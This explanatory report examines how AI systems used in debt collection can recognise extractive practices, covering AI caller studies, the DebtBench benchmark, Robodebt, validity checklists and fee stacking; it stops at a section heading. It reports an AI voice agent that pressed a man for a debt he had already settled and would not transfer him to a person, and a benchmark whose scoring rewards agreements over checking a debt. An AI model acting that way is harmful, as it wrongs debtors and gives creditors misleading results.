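# Criteria for recognizing extractive debt collection by AI systems

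## Background: debt collection, AI collectors and the word "extractive"

Debt collection is the work of getting people to pay overdue debts. The creditor may be a bank, a landlord or a hospital, or a public body such as a court, a city or a tax office. Creditors do some of this work themselves and pass some of it to specialist firms. Both now use software to score accounts, call debtors and negotiate instalments.

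Most debt collection is ordinary and lawful, and both lending and public services depend on it. But some lawful collection takes far more from people than the debt seems to warrant, as when a family loses a house over a modest unpaid tax. Critics call this kind of collection extractive. An agency, court, creditor or company that uses an AI system in debt collection (the deployer) therefore needs to know whether the system can recognise these cases from the files it is given, using signs definite enough for another person to check.

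### From first bill to seizure

A private debt starts with a bill and a due date. If the date passes without payment, the creditor sends reminders, adds a late fee if the contract allows one, and begins to call. After some months (about six for a US credit card), the creditor writes off the balance in its accounts, but the debtor still owes the money. The creditor then either hires a collection agency, which works for a commission, or sells the debt to a debt buyer, which pays a fraction of the face value and keeps whatever it recovers. Whoever holds the debt can sue. Many defendants in US debt suits never respond, and the court then enters a default judgment for the claimant, usually without testing the evidence.

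A court judgment lets a creditor compel payment. The creditor can garnish wages, which means the employer sends it part of each paycheck. US federal law caps this at a quarter of disposable earnings for ordinary consumer debts. The creditor can also empty a bank account or place a lien on a house, a claim that the owner normally has to clear before selling.

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier stages of collection at one large Chinese online lender. The lender sends only text messages and app notifications on the first day past due, and starts calling on day 2. Outside agencies handle about 60% of overdue debts in days 26 to 59, about 80% in days 60 to 84, and nearly all of them after that. At day 90 the lender declares a default and reports the borrower to credit agencies. It can sue borrowers who have the money but refuse to pay. Those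 who lose and still refuse go on a court blacklist that bars them from air travel and buying property. Collection also gets more expensive as the debt ages. Pay for the lender's own callers came to 1.05% of what they recovered in days 2 to 10, while the agencies took 28.8% of what they recovered in days 91 to 180, though their share fell to 16.8% in the following half-year.

A government that collects a public debt often also makes the rules for collecting it. The debt may begin as a parking ticket, a criminal sentence, a tax assessment or a demand to repay a benefit. A missed deadline brings a penalty, and some jurisdictions then suspend the debtor's driving licence or issue a warrant. Many governments hire private agencies to call and write to debtors. Governments can often collect without a lawsuit. The US Internal Revenue Service can take wages or a bank balance once it has sent the notices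 required by statute, and a county can put a lien on a home for unpaid property tax and eventually foreclose. The main US statute on collectors' conduct, the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, covers debts from consumer transactions, and courts have generally read it to exclude taxes and fines. So for the debts that can lead to seizure most quickly, the fact that a collector broke no rule is little reassurance that the debtor was treated fairly.

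Public bills mix charges that have different purposes. A fine is a punishment, and a fee recovers the cost of a service, such as processing a court filing. A surcharge is charged on top of a fine or fee to pay for something else, such as a courthouse building fund. The principal is the sum originally owed, before any charge for lateness or collection. Anything added to the principal is an add-on charge, such as interest, late fees, payment fees or a collector's commission.

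A ratio of late charges to principal means little unless its author says which amount counts as the principal. The Chinese lender charges late fees of 0.1% a day on the overdue amount, plus extra interest. The average late borrower paid late charges equal to 0.7% of the overdue amount, the median borrower paid 0.2%, and a few very late borrowers paid between 10% and 30%. These percentages are of the missed instalment, which averaged 1,128 yuan (about 160 US dollars). The balance left on the loan averaged 6,474 yuan, so dividing the same charges by the balance would give a ratio several times lower.

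### What AI systems do in collection

Much of the AI used in debt collection does not talk to debtors. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI in Debt Collection*, John McNamara, a former senior official at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau who now works for a vendor of collection software, lists applications already in use. Models score accounts and sort them into groups that get different treatment. They also choose when and how to contact debtors, and propose payment plans and settlements. Agencies that could once review only a small share of their collectors' calls can now use software to check nearly all of them for problems of tone or content.

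McNamara considers these back-office uses safer than systems that talk or write to consumers, and is most wary of outbound voice bots. A generative model may draft a letter that omits a legally required disclosure, or miss the legal significance of a reply. The same models can draft a court claim from a creditor's ledger, and an error in the ledger then becomes a false allegation in the claim.

Firms are using the voice bots anyway. Pedro Fernández, a co-founder of the start-up Altur, says its AI agents make more than 2.5 million debt calls a month, according to a Futurism article relaying a report in Wired. That is the company's own figure, and it does not measure the American market. According to its profile at Y Combinator, the start-up investor, Altur launched in Mexico, collects for banks there and recovered over 6 million dollars in its first six months. Still, that call volume at one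 young firm suggests that AI calling is well past the pilot stage. The same Futurism article describes an AI agent that pursued a man over a 266-dollar debt he had already settled.

### How well AI callers collect

The best evidence on what happens when software replaces a human caller comes from Choi and colleagues, whose data cover more than 22 million cases at the Chinese lender. Two features of the lender's procedures let them separate the effect of the caller from that of the borrower.

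The first is a cut-off at 300 yuan (about 42 dollars) of remaining principal. Nearly all newly late debts at or below it stay with AI callers for good, while larger ones move to humans by day 6 at the latest. A borrower who owes 299 yuan hardly differs from one who owes 301, so a jump in repayment at the cut-off should reflect who was calling. This is called a regression discontinuity design. The outcome is the present value of everything the borrower has repaid by a given day, divided by the amount overdue on day 2. On day 2 the AI side was 4 percentage points below the human side, which averaged 21%. The gap widened to 9 points by day 30 and was about 5 points after a year.

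The second is a proper experiment. Each month the lender draws a random tenth of its larger cases, and Choi and colleagues use the ones where the borrower is late for the second time. AI callers handle half of these cases on days 2 to 5 and humans take over afterwards, while humans handle the other half throughout.

| Day past due | Repayment gap, AI first versus always human |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9 percentage points |
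| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 2 points |
| 30 | 0.8 points |
| 360 | 0.7 points |

Borrowers contacted by the AI for four days had still repaid slightly less after a further year of human calls than borrowers contacted only by humans. They were also 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly payment. This seems to be partly because the AI obtained a promise to pay on the first answered call 21 percentage points less often than a human did, and borrowers were more likely to break promises made to the AI.

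The study's measurement of skill does not carry over very far to 2026. Its caller had an obviously synthetic voice, followed a script, and sorted whatever the borrower said into seven categories. When a borrower said he had already paid, it asked him to check his own account. Current voice agents run on language models and can hold a conversation, so the gap has probably narrowed. Two other points from the study hold up better.

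Human callers recovered more than the AI partly because they put pressure on borrowers through family and colleagues. The lender asks each borrower to name emergency contacts, usually parents and colleagues, who have no legal duty to pay. In the first days of a delinquency, human callers rang these people much more often than the AI did. In April 2022 the lender stopped all such calls before day 5, and the AI's deficit through day 4 shrank from 13.3 points to 9.4. A recovery rate is therefore not evidence of how well a collector treats debtors. Even a low rate doesn't show that a collector is mild, since late fees keep running while the debt stays open.

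Cost also matters, because an extra AI call costs almost nothing. Human callers at this lender ease off as a debt ages, but the AI kept calling each late borrower almost twice a day through day 360, over balances of around 40 dollars. Once Choi and colleagues subtracted callers' pay, the human advantage on these small debts was no longer statistically significant after about eight months. Wages discourage a lender from having people chase 40 dollars for a year. With AI calls, nothing in the lender's accounts provides a similar limit, so someone has to set one explicitly.

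### What DebtBench rewards

*Everyone is unique* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents DebtBench, a benchmark for AI agents that negotiate debt repayment. It was built from 1,000 real conversations supplied by a financial technology firm and contains 11,000 synthetic debtors, each with finances, a temperament, a level of legal knowledge and a life story. One language model plays the debtor and the model under test plays the collector. They negotiate a discount of up to 30%, the share to pay upfront, the number of days allowed for that payment, and the number of monthly instalments.

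The benchmark scores nine things. Four measure negotiation: how often the parties reach an agreement, in how many turns, how much of the debt survives the discount, and how fast the money comes in. Three are marks from another language model for satisfaction, emotional support and communication. The remaining two test whether the debtor can afford the plan, and their formulas repay a close look. A plan counts as sustainable if

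$$0.95 \times \text{monthly income} \times \text{number of instalments} \;\ge\; \text{debt left after discount and first payment.}$$

A monthly instalment passes the test as long as it takes no more than 95% of the debtor's income, with nothing set aside for rent or food. One synthetic debtor in the paper earns 180 yuan a day and says she barely covers the basics. An instalment of 5,130 yuan out of her 5,400 a month would pass. The short-term test similarly lets the first payment take 85% of the debtor's assets plus whatever she earns before it falls due. Unsurprisingly, most models score above 90% on both tests.

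Yang and colleagues also trained an agent of their own, DebtGPT, and its reward is narrower than the benchmark. The training procedure simulates how a conversation would continue after each candidate reply and favours replies that lead to a higher value of

$$R = w_{\text{aq}} R_{\text{aq}} + w_{\text{ie}} R_{\text{ie}}.$$

$R_{\text{aq}}$ stands for how favourable the final agreement is to the creditor, and $R_{\text{ie}}$ for how empathetic, respectful, transparent and clear a language model judges the conversation to be. The weights $w$ set the balance between the two. The debtor's means are considered only loosely, when a model screens the candidate replies for feasibility. DebtGPT did well by the method's own standard, reaching agreement in 84.1% of test conversations, against 73.2% for the untrained model of the same size. With an unemployed debtor called Leo, the untrained model gave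 a 20% discount. DebtGPT conceded a smaller first payment and a longer schedule but no discount, which Yang and colleagues rate as the better deal.

None of this makes DebtGPT an extractive collector. Leo owes the money in the scenario, and twelve instalments without a penalty is fairly ordinary. Yang and colleagues describe the agent as a research simulation that would need human checks and regulatory review before any real use. But the prompts treat the debt as a fact, and no score depends on whether the person owes it or whether the amount is right. A conversation without an agreement counts as zero recovery, so an agent that stopped to check whether the debt had already been paid would score lower. A courteous agent that collected the wrong amount in full would score very well.

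### Valid law, extractive result

One answer is that a collector, human or AI, should simply obey the law. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) develop the general version of this idea in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They define legal alignment as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. For them, the main attraction is that legislatures and courts make law in public and have to answer for it, while a company writes its model's instructions largely in private. They also regard legal alignment as a lower bound on good conduct. Among their open questions is whether an AI system should uphold tax laws that are extractive and harm most of the population when nobody has successfully challenged their legality. They then ask the same question about tax laws that mainly harm a minority too politically weak to get them changed.

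Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned AI system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, but they are less certain about laws that reflect or deepen inequality. They raise a serious concern that an AI that chooses which laws to follow makes the law less predictable and its application less equal, and could in time weaken the rule of law. Prosecutors and judges already exercise similar discretion, but they do so under their own names and within institutions that can overrule them. Kolt and colleagues suggest anchoring AI systems in international human rights as one possible solution, which would cover the gravest cases but probably offer little guidance on a late fee.

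The passage also leaves the word "extractive" undefined. That does no harm in a list of open questions, but a system processing tax bills needs a definition, because it should not treat extractive taxes differently from unpopular ones if it cannot tell them apart. A system can also do the lawful task and report its concern to a responsible person, so it need not choose between obeying and disobeying.

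### What the word adds

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson did most to popularize the word "extractive" with *Why Nations Fail* (2012), their study of why some countries stay poor. They call economic institutions extractive when the rules take income and wealth from one part of society to benefit another, and they link these to political institutions that concentrate power in a few hands with few checks. They use large-scale examples, such as forced labour in the silver mines of the Spanish-ruled Andes. They contrast extractive institutions with inclusive ones, which provide secure property for most people, impartial law and open entry into trades.

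Acemoglu and Robinson's theory partly applies to a collection file. It gives a reason to check where the money goes and whether the people who pay have any say over the rule, which is the worry in Kolt and colleagues' second tax example. But the theory is about whole societies, and we can't infer the character of a single practice from that of the society, or the reverse. A country with inclusive institutions can run a predatory traffic court. Acemoglu and Robinson also hold that inclusive institutions need an effective central state, which has to tax, so a heavy tax is not a sign of extraction in their sense.

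Exploitation is closer in meaning to "extractive". Alan Wertheimer's *Exploitation* (1996), a standard philosophical treatment, starts from the idea that one party exploits another by taking unfair advantage of them. Wertheimer argues that this can happen even in a deal that both sides enter willingly and gain from. The unfairness then lies in the terms, and for many transactions he proposes judging them against the price that a competitive market would produce.

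That account fits lending better than collection. A loan at a ruinous rate may exploit the borrower when it is signed, even if the collector later asks for only the contractual balance. But a person who owes a court fine made no deal, and fines have no market price to compare it with. Another difference seems to me decisive for collection work...

exploitation needs somebody who comes out ahead. Collection can ruin a debtor to nobody's benefit. Suppose a city spends 400 dollars to recover a 100-dollar fine, and the debtor loses a job along the way because the city suspended her licence. Nobody took advantage of her in Wertheimer's sense, since the city is worse off too. Acemoglu and Robinson's definition misses the case for the same reason.

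A working definition of "extractive" for debt collection should therefore focus on what the debtor loses, regardless of who gains. A collection practice is extractive when it takes much more than the debt, its cost or its purpose justifies from people with little power to avoid it. "Cost" applies to fees, which are charged for a service, and "purpose" applies to fines, which exist to punish or deter and so have no cost to match. "Little power to avoid it" excludes customers who choose an expensive payment method when a free one is easily available.

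"Extractive" therefore differs in meaning from "illegal," "harsh" and "burdensome." A collector who calls about a correct balance at an hour the law forbids has acted illegally but extracted nothing. Kolt and colleagues worry about the reverse case, collection that is lawful but extractive. Harshness describes the collector's manner. A rude caller may be collecting an accurate and fair debt, while a gentle one collecting a grossly inflated debt would get high interaction scores in DebtBench. A large income tax bill or a mortgage payment can be a burden, but if the sum matches what the person owes and the creditor adds little to it, the hardship comes from the size of the debt rather than from its collection.

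"Much more" and "justifies" are open to argument, and whether anyone can call something "extractive" without taking a political side is also disputed. The definition is useful mainly as a guide to what to look for.

### From a marker to a criterion

A marker is an observable feature of a bill, a file or a rule that counts as evidence of an extractive practice. A criterion is a marker with a threshold and a stated consequence for crossing it. For example, "add-on charges divided by principal" is a marker, and "if that ratio exceeds 1, report the file to a supervisor before sending the next letter" is a criterion (the figure 1 is only illustrative). "The charges look high" is neither a marker nor a criterion.

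Such a rule is operational, meaning that a system can apply it and an outsider can audit the result, when it has data, a threshold and a known error rate. The data must be in the file or otherwise available to the system. Dates, payments and itemised charges usually are, but a debtor's income often is not, and a system that guesses income from a postcode is relying on a stereotype instead of an observation. The threshold must be set before the case arrives. Otherwise the system can find any bill excessive, or none, depending on how someone phrased the request.

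People tend to skip the error rate. Choi and colleagues give a small example of how to measure it. Their AI caller labelled each call according to whether the borrower had promised to pay. A research assistant then read 200 transcripts without seeing the labels. The assistant agreed with the AI on 84 of the 100 calls it had marked as containing a promise and 95 of the 100 it had marked as containing none. From these results, Choi and colleagues could work out that the AI overstated the share of calls with a promise by about 4 percentage points.

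Testing a marker for extraction in the same way would show how many legitimate collections it wrongly flags (false positives) and how many extractive ones it misses. When extraction is rare, false positives can outnumber correct flags even if the marker seems accurate. If 200 of 10,000 files are extractive, a marker that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 180 extractive files and 490 legitimate ones, so nearly three in four flags will be false. These figures are invented, but any deployer with a high volume of mostly sound debts will face the same problem.

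Errors can only be counted against a right answer, and the question of whether a practice is extractive may not have one, unlike the question of whether a borrower promised to pay. People disagree even when judging a single conversation. When Yang and colleagues had five people with financial experience rate the interaction quality of the same 200 dialogues, the raters agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). If reviewers of collection files agree no better than that, an error rate measured against their verdicts will depend partly on who the reviewers were. This is a reason to prefer narrow markers, such as whether a payment is missing from the ledger, which two people can agree on even if they disagree about whether a city's fines are extractive.

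Five markers look promising on these terms, though they require different amounts of information to detect. Doubtful validity means there is a specific reason to doubt that this person owes this sum to this claimant, or that the claimant can still enforce the debt. Fee stacking means adding several charges to one debt. Both can often be detected from a single file. Detecting collection costs above the principal also requires figures from the collector's books, and sometimes information about the debtor's life. A poverty penalty is an extra charge or sanction that falls on people because they cannot pay at once and in full, and it can usually be found in the rule or the fee schedule. Regressive incidence means that a charge takes a larger share of income from poorer payers than from richer ones. It cannot be detected from any single bill, because it depends on who pays across the whole population,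 and most collection software doesn't have that data.

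## Debts of doubtful validity

The other four markers apply only if there is a debt. A late fee, for example, can be excessive only in relation to something the person owes, so a system should check validity first. This marker requires a specific reason to doubt that the debt is valid, and a general dislike of debt buyers is not one.

### How a claim can fail

The collector may have the wrong person, often someone who shares the debtor's name or has moved into the debtor's old home. The amount may be wrong because a refund never reached the account. The debtor may already have paid or settled.

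A debt can also be too old to sue on. Every US state sets a deadline for debt suits, from three years in Mississippi to ten in Rhode Island, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020). In most states the debt survives the deadline and a collector may still ask for payment, but the debtor can refuse without risking a judgment. Collectors therefore have a motive not to mention the deadline. The collection agency Convergent sent people "settlement offers" without telling them that it could no longer enforce their debts in court. After the Washington State Attorney General's Office took up the matter, Convergent agreed to pay more than $1.6 million, including full restitution to 1,400 people.

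Sometimes the claimant can't prove that it owns the debt. Debt buyers purchase accounts in bulk, sometimes from other buyers, so ownership depends on an unbroken series of sales, known as the chain of title. If one sale is missing from the record, the debtor may pay a company that has no right to the money and still owe the debt to its actual owner.

A charge may also lack legal authority. A collector might add a "processing fee" that neither the contract nor any statute allows, or a tax office might deny an exemption the owner was entitled to, as the family in the Michigan foreclosure case *Pung v. Isabella County* contends. Sometimes a faulty calculation produces a demand for money that was never owed.

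A debt isn't doubtful just because the debtor can't afford to pay it. A nurse who owes 900 dollars on a credit card and whose rent has just gone up may need more time, but her debt is valid. If a system treated hardship like hers as a reason to doubt the balance, it would mark many valid debts as suspect, and rechecking the ledger wouldn't help her.

### The settled 266-dollar dispute

In the 2026 case that Futurism relayed from Wired, a voice agent named Eve called a man referred to as Ben on behalf of the collection company ProCollect. The call concerned a 266-dollar dispute with a former landlord, which Ben had already settled. The agent asked whether he wanted to pay by card or bank transfer and would not connect him to a person. Ben started testing its limits and drew it into a role play in which his debt was a giantess. After a few minutes, the system transferred him to a human, who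 confirmed that he had settled the debt.

The story is second-hand and seems to rest largely on Ben's own account. If it is accurate, ProCollect had access to the information that cleared him, since an employee confirmed it during the same call. Futurism blames such errors on debt spreadsheets that creditors sell and buyers resell, but its account doesn't show that the landlord had sold this debt. A simpler explanation is that nobody had given the agent access to the settlement record or a rule for what to do when a debtor reports a settlement. The scripted caller that Choi and colleagues studied had much the same fault, and a more fluent voice does not fix it. When a debtor says a debt is settled, the agent should stop asking for money until a person has checked the claim.

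### Robodebt and the averaging of income

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, raised false debts on a large scale. It did not use AI in the modern sense. Its central error was to divide people's annual income evenly across fortnights, as if they had earned the same amount in each one.

Australian working-age benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings every two weeks, and the benefits agency, Centrelink, reduced the payment once earnings passed a set amount. The tax office held a coarser record of what each employer had paid the person over a year, or over the length of the job. Robodebt turned the difference between these records into a debt in four steps:

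1. Software compared the employer's total with the earnings the person had reported to Centrelink.
2. Where the two differed, Centrelink sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the figures, sometimes for work done years earlier.
3. If the person did not reply, or no longer had payslips, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights.
4. It recalculated the benefit for each fortnight from that average and treated any difference from what Centrelink had paid as a debt.

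An example with invented figures shows the problem. Suppose the benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200. A woman is out of work for 13 fortnights, correctly reports no earnings and receives the full benefit. She then finds a job, leaves the benefit and earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for the remaining 13. Her annual pay is 26,000 dollars, so the average is 1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights when she had no work. The software then calculates

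$$\text{entitlement per fortnight} = 600 - 0.5 \times (1000 - 200) = 200,$$

$$\text{alleged debt} = 13 \times (600 - 200) = 5200.$$

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging a person's annual income across fortnights. Averaging is reliable only when earnings are steady, and people who move on and off benefits often have irregular earnings, so the scheme could demand money from someone who owed nothing. Robodebt also left recipients to disprove the average, whereas Centrelink staff had often asked employers for payslips when records disagreed.

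In July 2023, a Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that the social services department had received internal legal advice in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. Tribunal members later ruled against averaged debts, but the government neither appealed those rulings nor stopped the practice. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that an average alone could not establish a debt, and in 2020 it promised to refund about 721 million Australian dollars on some 470,000 debts. The Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after Centrelink pursued them for debts.

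A Robodebt file could name the right person and add up correctly but still contain an error. To find it, a reviewer had to ask where the fortnightly income figure came from, so that question belongs at the top of a checklist.

### Proof that the law already requires

Under the US Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a collector must send the debtor a validation notice within five days of first contact. Regulation F, the rule that implements the Act, requires the notice to start from the balance on a reference date, such as the date of the last statement or payment, and to itemise interest, fees, payments and credits since then. Its model form includes boxes for "This is not my debt" and "The amount is wrong". If the debtor disputes the debt in writing within 30 days, the collector must stop collecting until it sends verification. The Act also forbids collecting a charge that neither the contract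 nor the law permits, and Regulation F forbids suing or threatening to sue over a debt after the statute of limitations has expired.

Debt verification is a weaker check than the term suggests. In *Chaudhry v. Gallerizzo* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the collector need only confirm in writing that the amount it is demanding is what the creditor claims is owed. The confirmation therefore repeats any mistake in the creditor's ledger.

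Some states require more of debt buyers. In California, according to Debt Collection Lab's *More Paper in California*, a debt buyer must hold certain documents and information before it contacts anyone. If it sues, it must make specific allegations and attach documentation of the debt. To get a default judgment, it must also supply business records and a sworn declaration that they are authentic. New York's Consumer Credit Fairness Act of 2021 set a three-year limit for suits on consumer credit, and a late payment no longer restarts that period. A debt buyer seeking a default judgment in New York needs sworn statements from the original creditor and from each company that later sold the debt.

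Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a complaint certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its factual claims have or will likely have evidentiary support. State courts, which hear most debt suits, have similar rules. Lawyers who file many suits may have little time for this inquiry. In 2014 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau alleged that one lawyer at the Georgia firm Frederick J. Hanna & Associates had signed more than 130,000 debt suits in two years. A lawyer who spent every working day on nothing else would have had less than two minutes for each suit. The firm settled the following year.

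Software makes filing cheaper still. In The New York Times' *It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026), the Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom says that the marginal cost of a suit has fallen, so debt buyers can profit from smaller balances. Cheaper filing does not by itself make a proper inquiry cheaper, and a lawyer who skips the inquiry risks sanctions. Brescia (2024) recounts in *Robots vs. Predators* that judges have already sanctioned lawyers who filed AI-written documents citing cases that did not exist. An AI system that drafts debt claims should therefore show the signing lawyer which record supports each allegation, and leave a visible gap where it found none.

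### How often the proof is missing

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published the first empirical study of debt buyers in 2013. It covered nearly 90 million accounts bought by nine large firms, which had paid an average of about 4 cents per dollar of debt. The sellers usually passed on the debtor's name, the balance and the date of last payment, but not whether the debtor had disputed the debt. Most contracts disclaimed any warranty that the data were accurate. Consumers disputed about a million debts a year, and the buyers verified about half of them.

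Narita, in *Where's The Beef?*, a reply on a collection industry site, objected that the FTC had produced no evidence of buyers using inaccurate information. The objection is fair, since the FTC acknowledged that it had not studied accuracy or how buyers behave in court. But for the same reason, the study is not evidence that buyers' information was accurate or that they behaved properly in court. The roughly 500,000 debts that went unverified each year may have been mostly real debts with poor records, but the study does not establish this.

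Courts seldom settle whether a debt is valid. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a research and policy organisation, found that over the decade before its 2020 report, more than 70% of debt suits ended in default judgments where data existed. Pew's *To Reform Debt Collection Litigation, Courts Need Better Data* (2022) puts the figure at up to 82%. At least 2 million debt suits were filed in 2022 (Pew, 2024), so even the lower rate would mean well over a million default judgments a year. Law360's *Is Now The Time To Reform How Courts Handle Debt Cases?* reports Pew's finding that only 11 states required documented proof of the debt when the defendant was absent.

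A default judgment shows only that nobody contested the claim, and many people who fail to respond surely owe the money. The Pew Charitable Trusts also cite a study of Utah cases in which 53% of defendants with a lawyer won, compared with 19% of those without one. Lawyers probably choose stronger cases, which would account for some of the gap. Still, a win rate above half is hard to reconcile with the idea that debt claims are nearly always valid.

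The most direct recent evidence comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026), which audited 188 debt-buyer cases in Los Angeles where the court had granted a default judgment. It found that 4% had a defect that should have prevented judgment altogether, such as a missed deadline or no proof of ownership. In 10% the court should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the claimant should have corrected before judgment. The 4% is about eight cases, so the true rate could easily be half or double that.

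California had some of the strictest documentation rules in the country when these judgments were entered, which suggests that the problem is enforcement. The court's research attorneys have about four minutes to review each file, and the files average 55 pages. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, six had a defect serious enough to bar judgment, but the court rejected none on the grounds that Worledge and colleagues audited. In 2026, Virginia and Washington passed new proof requirements that oblige courts to confirm that the documents are accurate and authentic. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) warns that courts in California, Connecticut and Minnesota, which have similar rules, may not be checking the documents thoroughly.

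### A checklist for the file

The rules for debt buyers and the lesson of Robodebt suggest seven checks. Their order matters because a mistake in an early check makes the later answers useless. For example, a correctly added balance is no use if the income figure behind it is a guess or the debt belongs to someone else. The deadline for suing comes last because in most states missing it bars only the lawsuit.

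| Check | Fields to read | What the file alone can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the claim come from records or an estimate? | Source of each figure, method, period covered | Usually enough, if the file includes the method |
| 2. Is this the right person? | Name, date of birth, account number, last address held by the original creditor | A mismatch, but not a certain match |
| 3. Does the claimant own the debt or act for the owner? | Sale documents and account list for every transfer | Whether a link is missing |
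| 4. Has anyone paid, settled or discharged it? | Ledger, settlement letters, bankruptcy notices, past disputes | Only what reached the file |
| 5. Does the balance add up? | Starting balance, interest, fees, payments, credits | Whether the arithmetic is right |
| 6. Does a contract or statute allow each charge? | Contract, fee schedule, relevant law | Usually enough, if the system has the legal text |
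| 7. Can the claimant still sue? | Last payment, default and filing dates, state whose law applies | Usually enough, apart from events that pause the clock |

Each answer should be yes, no or unclear, and an unclear answer should never count as a pass. Worledge and colleagues follow that rule when they test their AI reviewer, because they think it should flag any file that needs more scrutiny. The output should also let someone retrace the work. Daily Journal's *Can AI reduce the work it creates* says a court should be able to see what a system reviewed, which rule it applied, and why it did or didn't flag a problem.

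Worledge and colleagues provide a good test of how well a language model performs these checks. Their Default Assistant retrieves the relevant pages, extracts quotations and tables, confirms that they appear in the original file, and only then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied". Law students reviewed cases with or without it, and the researchers compared the students' answers with a majority verdict from three trained annotators.

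| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and deadline | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the creditor wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of title | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Judgment request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

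The students with AI were also about 26% faster, averaged over the requirements. The system ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that newer ones have long surpassed, so a well-built checker could probably now do at least as well. But high accuracy can mislead when defects are rare. Only 6 of the 204 reviews involved a defective chain of title, so a reviewer who approved every file would have scored 97% on that requirement, better than the AI.

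Two trained annotators gave the same answer on the write-off balance 92% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.50, lower than the 0.57 that Yang and colleagues' raters reached on the tone of a conversation. The kappa was low partly because nearly every file passes, which makes chance agreement high. The raw agreement is reassuring, but documentary checks require more judgment than they appear to.

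These tests also measure only whether the documents support the claim. The address check, for example, can confirm that the complaint matches the original creditor's records, but it can't detect that the creditor opened the account for an identity thief. Likewise, a payment that a previous owner of the debt kept but never recorded won't appear in the current owner's ledger. The system has to ask the debtor or the original creditor about such facts and treat the reply as evidence.

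### Hard cases

Some debtors dispute everything, and may send a template letter from the internet that denies the debt, the amount and the claimant's right to collect without giving a reason. If this is the first written dispute and it arrives within the 30 days, a US collector must still pause and send verification. After that, Regulation F lets the collector treat a further dispute as duplicative if it is substantially the same and adds no new and material information. An AI system can apply the same test by comparing each letter with the last. A fourth letter saying "I deny this debt" changes nothing, but one saying "I paid on 3 May, and here is the bank reference" should reopen check 4, however many bad letters the debtor has sent before. The system should also treat verification as weak evidence, since repeating a claim doesn't prove it, whether the creditor or the debtor does so.

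Missing paperwork is harder to interpret when the debt may be real. Banks merge and lose contracts, and the 32% of Los Angeles cases with correctable errors probably include many people who owed exactly what the claimant said. How serious a gap is depends on who is making the claim. If the original lender has lost the contract but holds three years of statements and payments, there is little doubt that the debt exists or about who owns it. A debt buyer with the same statements but no record of the sale has a more serious gap, even if the debtor admits owing the money, because the debtor could end up paying twice. In either case, the sensible first step is to request the missing document, although the FTC found that sellers often restricted buyers' access to documents after a sale. A document that is still missing after a proper search is a better reason to doubt the claim than one that nobody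 has tried to find.

The most difficult case is a default judgment that is legally final but factually doubtful. Suppose a system that prepares wage garnishments notices that the court papers went to an address the debtor had left two years before the suit. Debt Collection Lab points out that defendants may stay silent because they never received proper notice, and that the sworn statements against them may come from people with no personal knowledge of the account. An AI system has no standing to overrule a court, and creditors could not rely on judgments if every collector's software could retry them. But the judgment does not establish that the employee whose wages are at stake is the person it names, or that nobody has paid since, so the checklist's identity and payment checks still apply in full.

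Doubts about the original debt need different treatment. Courts can set aside a default judgment, particularly when the defendant never received notice, but usually someone has to ask, and a debtor who doesn't know about the suit can't. The creditor's lawyer can find out whether the notice arrived and can agree to reopen the case. The system should therefore send the lawyer the two addresses and their dates before it prepares the garnishment, because otherwise the debtor may first learn of the suit when their pay is reduced.

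## Fee stacking

Fee stacking is the adding of several charges to one debt, and it can make even a valid debt several times what the person first owed. It takes three forms. A creditor can add separate charges to the same debt, as when a court adds a building surcharge and a security surcharge to one fine. A collector can charge a percentage of the whole balance, including earlier charges. A charge can also repeat, typically as another late fee for each missed deadline. One bill can combine all three.

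### A $299 bill

Suppose a court fines a driver $100 and adds $80 in surcharges. She misses the deadline, so the court adds a $50 late fee and sends the debt to an agency, which adds a collection surcharge of 30% of the balance.

| Charge | Amount | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | $100 | $100 |
| Court surcharges | $80 | $180 |
| Late fee | $50 | $230 |
| Collection surcharge, 30% of $230 | $69 | $299 |

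If the agency applied the same 30% to the fine alone, it would add $30 and the bill would be $260. The difference comes from including the other charges in the base:

$$0.30 \times (80 + 50) = 24 + 15 = 39.$$

The order of the charges also affects the total. If the agency had added its 30% before the court added the late fee, the bill would be $284. If the driver had missed two deadlines before the referral, the second $50 late fee would have cost her $65.

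A "30% collection fee" can also mean that the agency keeps 30% of whatever it recovers. To receive its full $230, the court would then have to demand about $329. In *Establishing Fair Payment Plans for NYC Fines and Fees*, Frazier (2026) writes that New York City's collectors keep 25% to 40%. Frazier, who works for a campaign group, the Fines and Fees Justice Center, also writes that agency fees and interest sometimes turn a $200 debt into $500. Adding a 40% commission in full would raise the $200 debt to only about $333, so interest or further charges must explain the rest. Frazier doesn't break the increase down.

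### Stacking and the recovery of real costs

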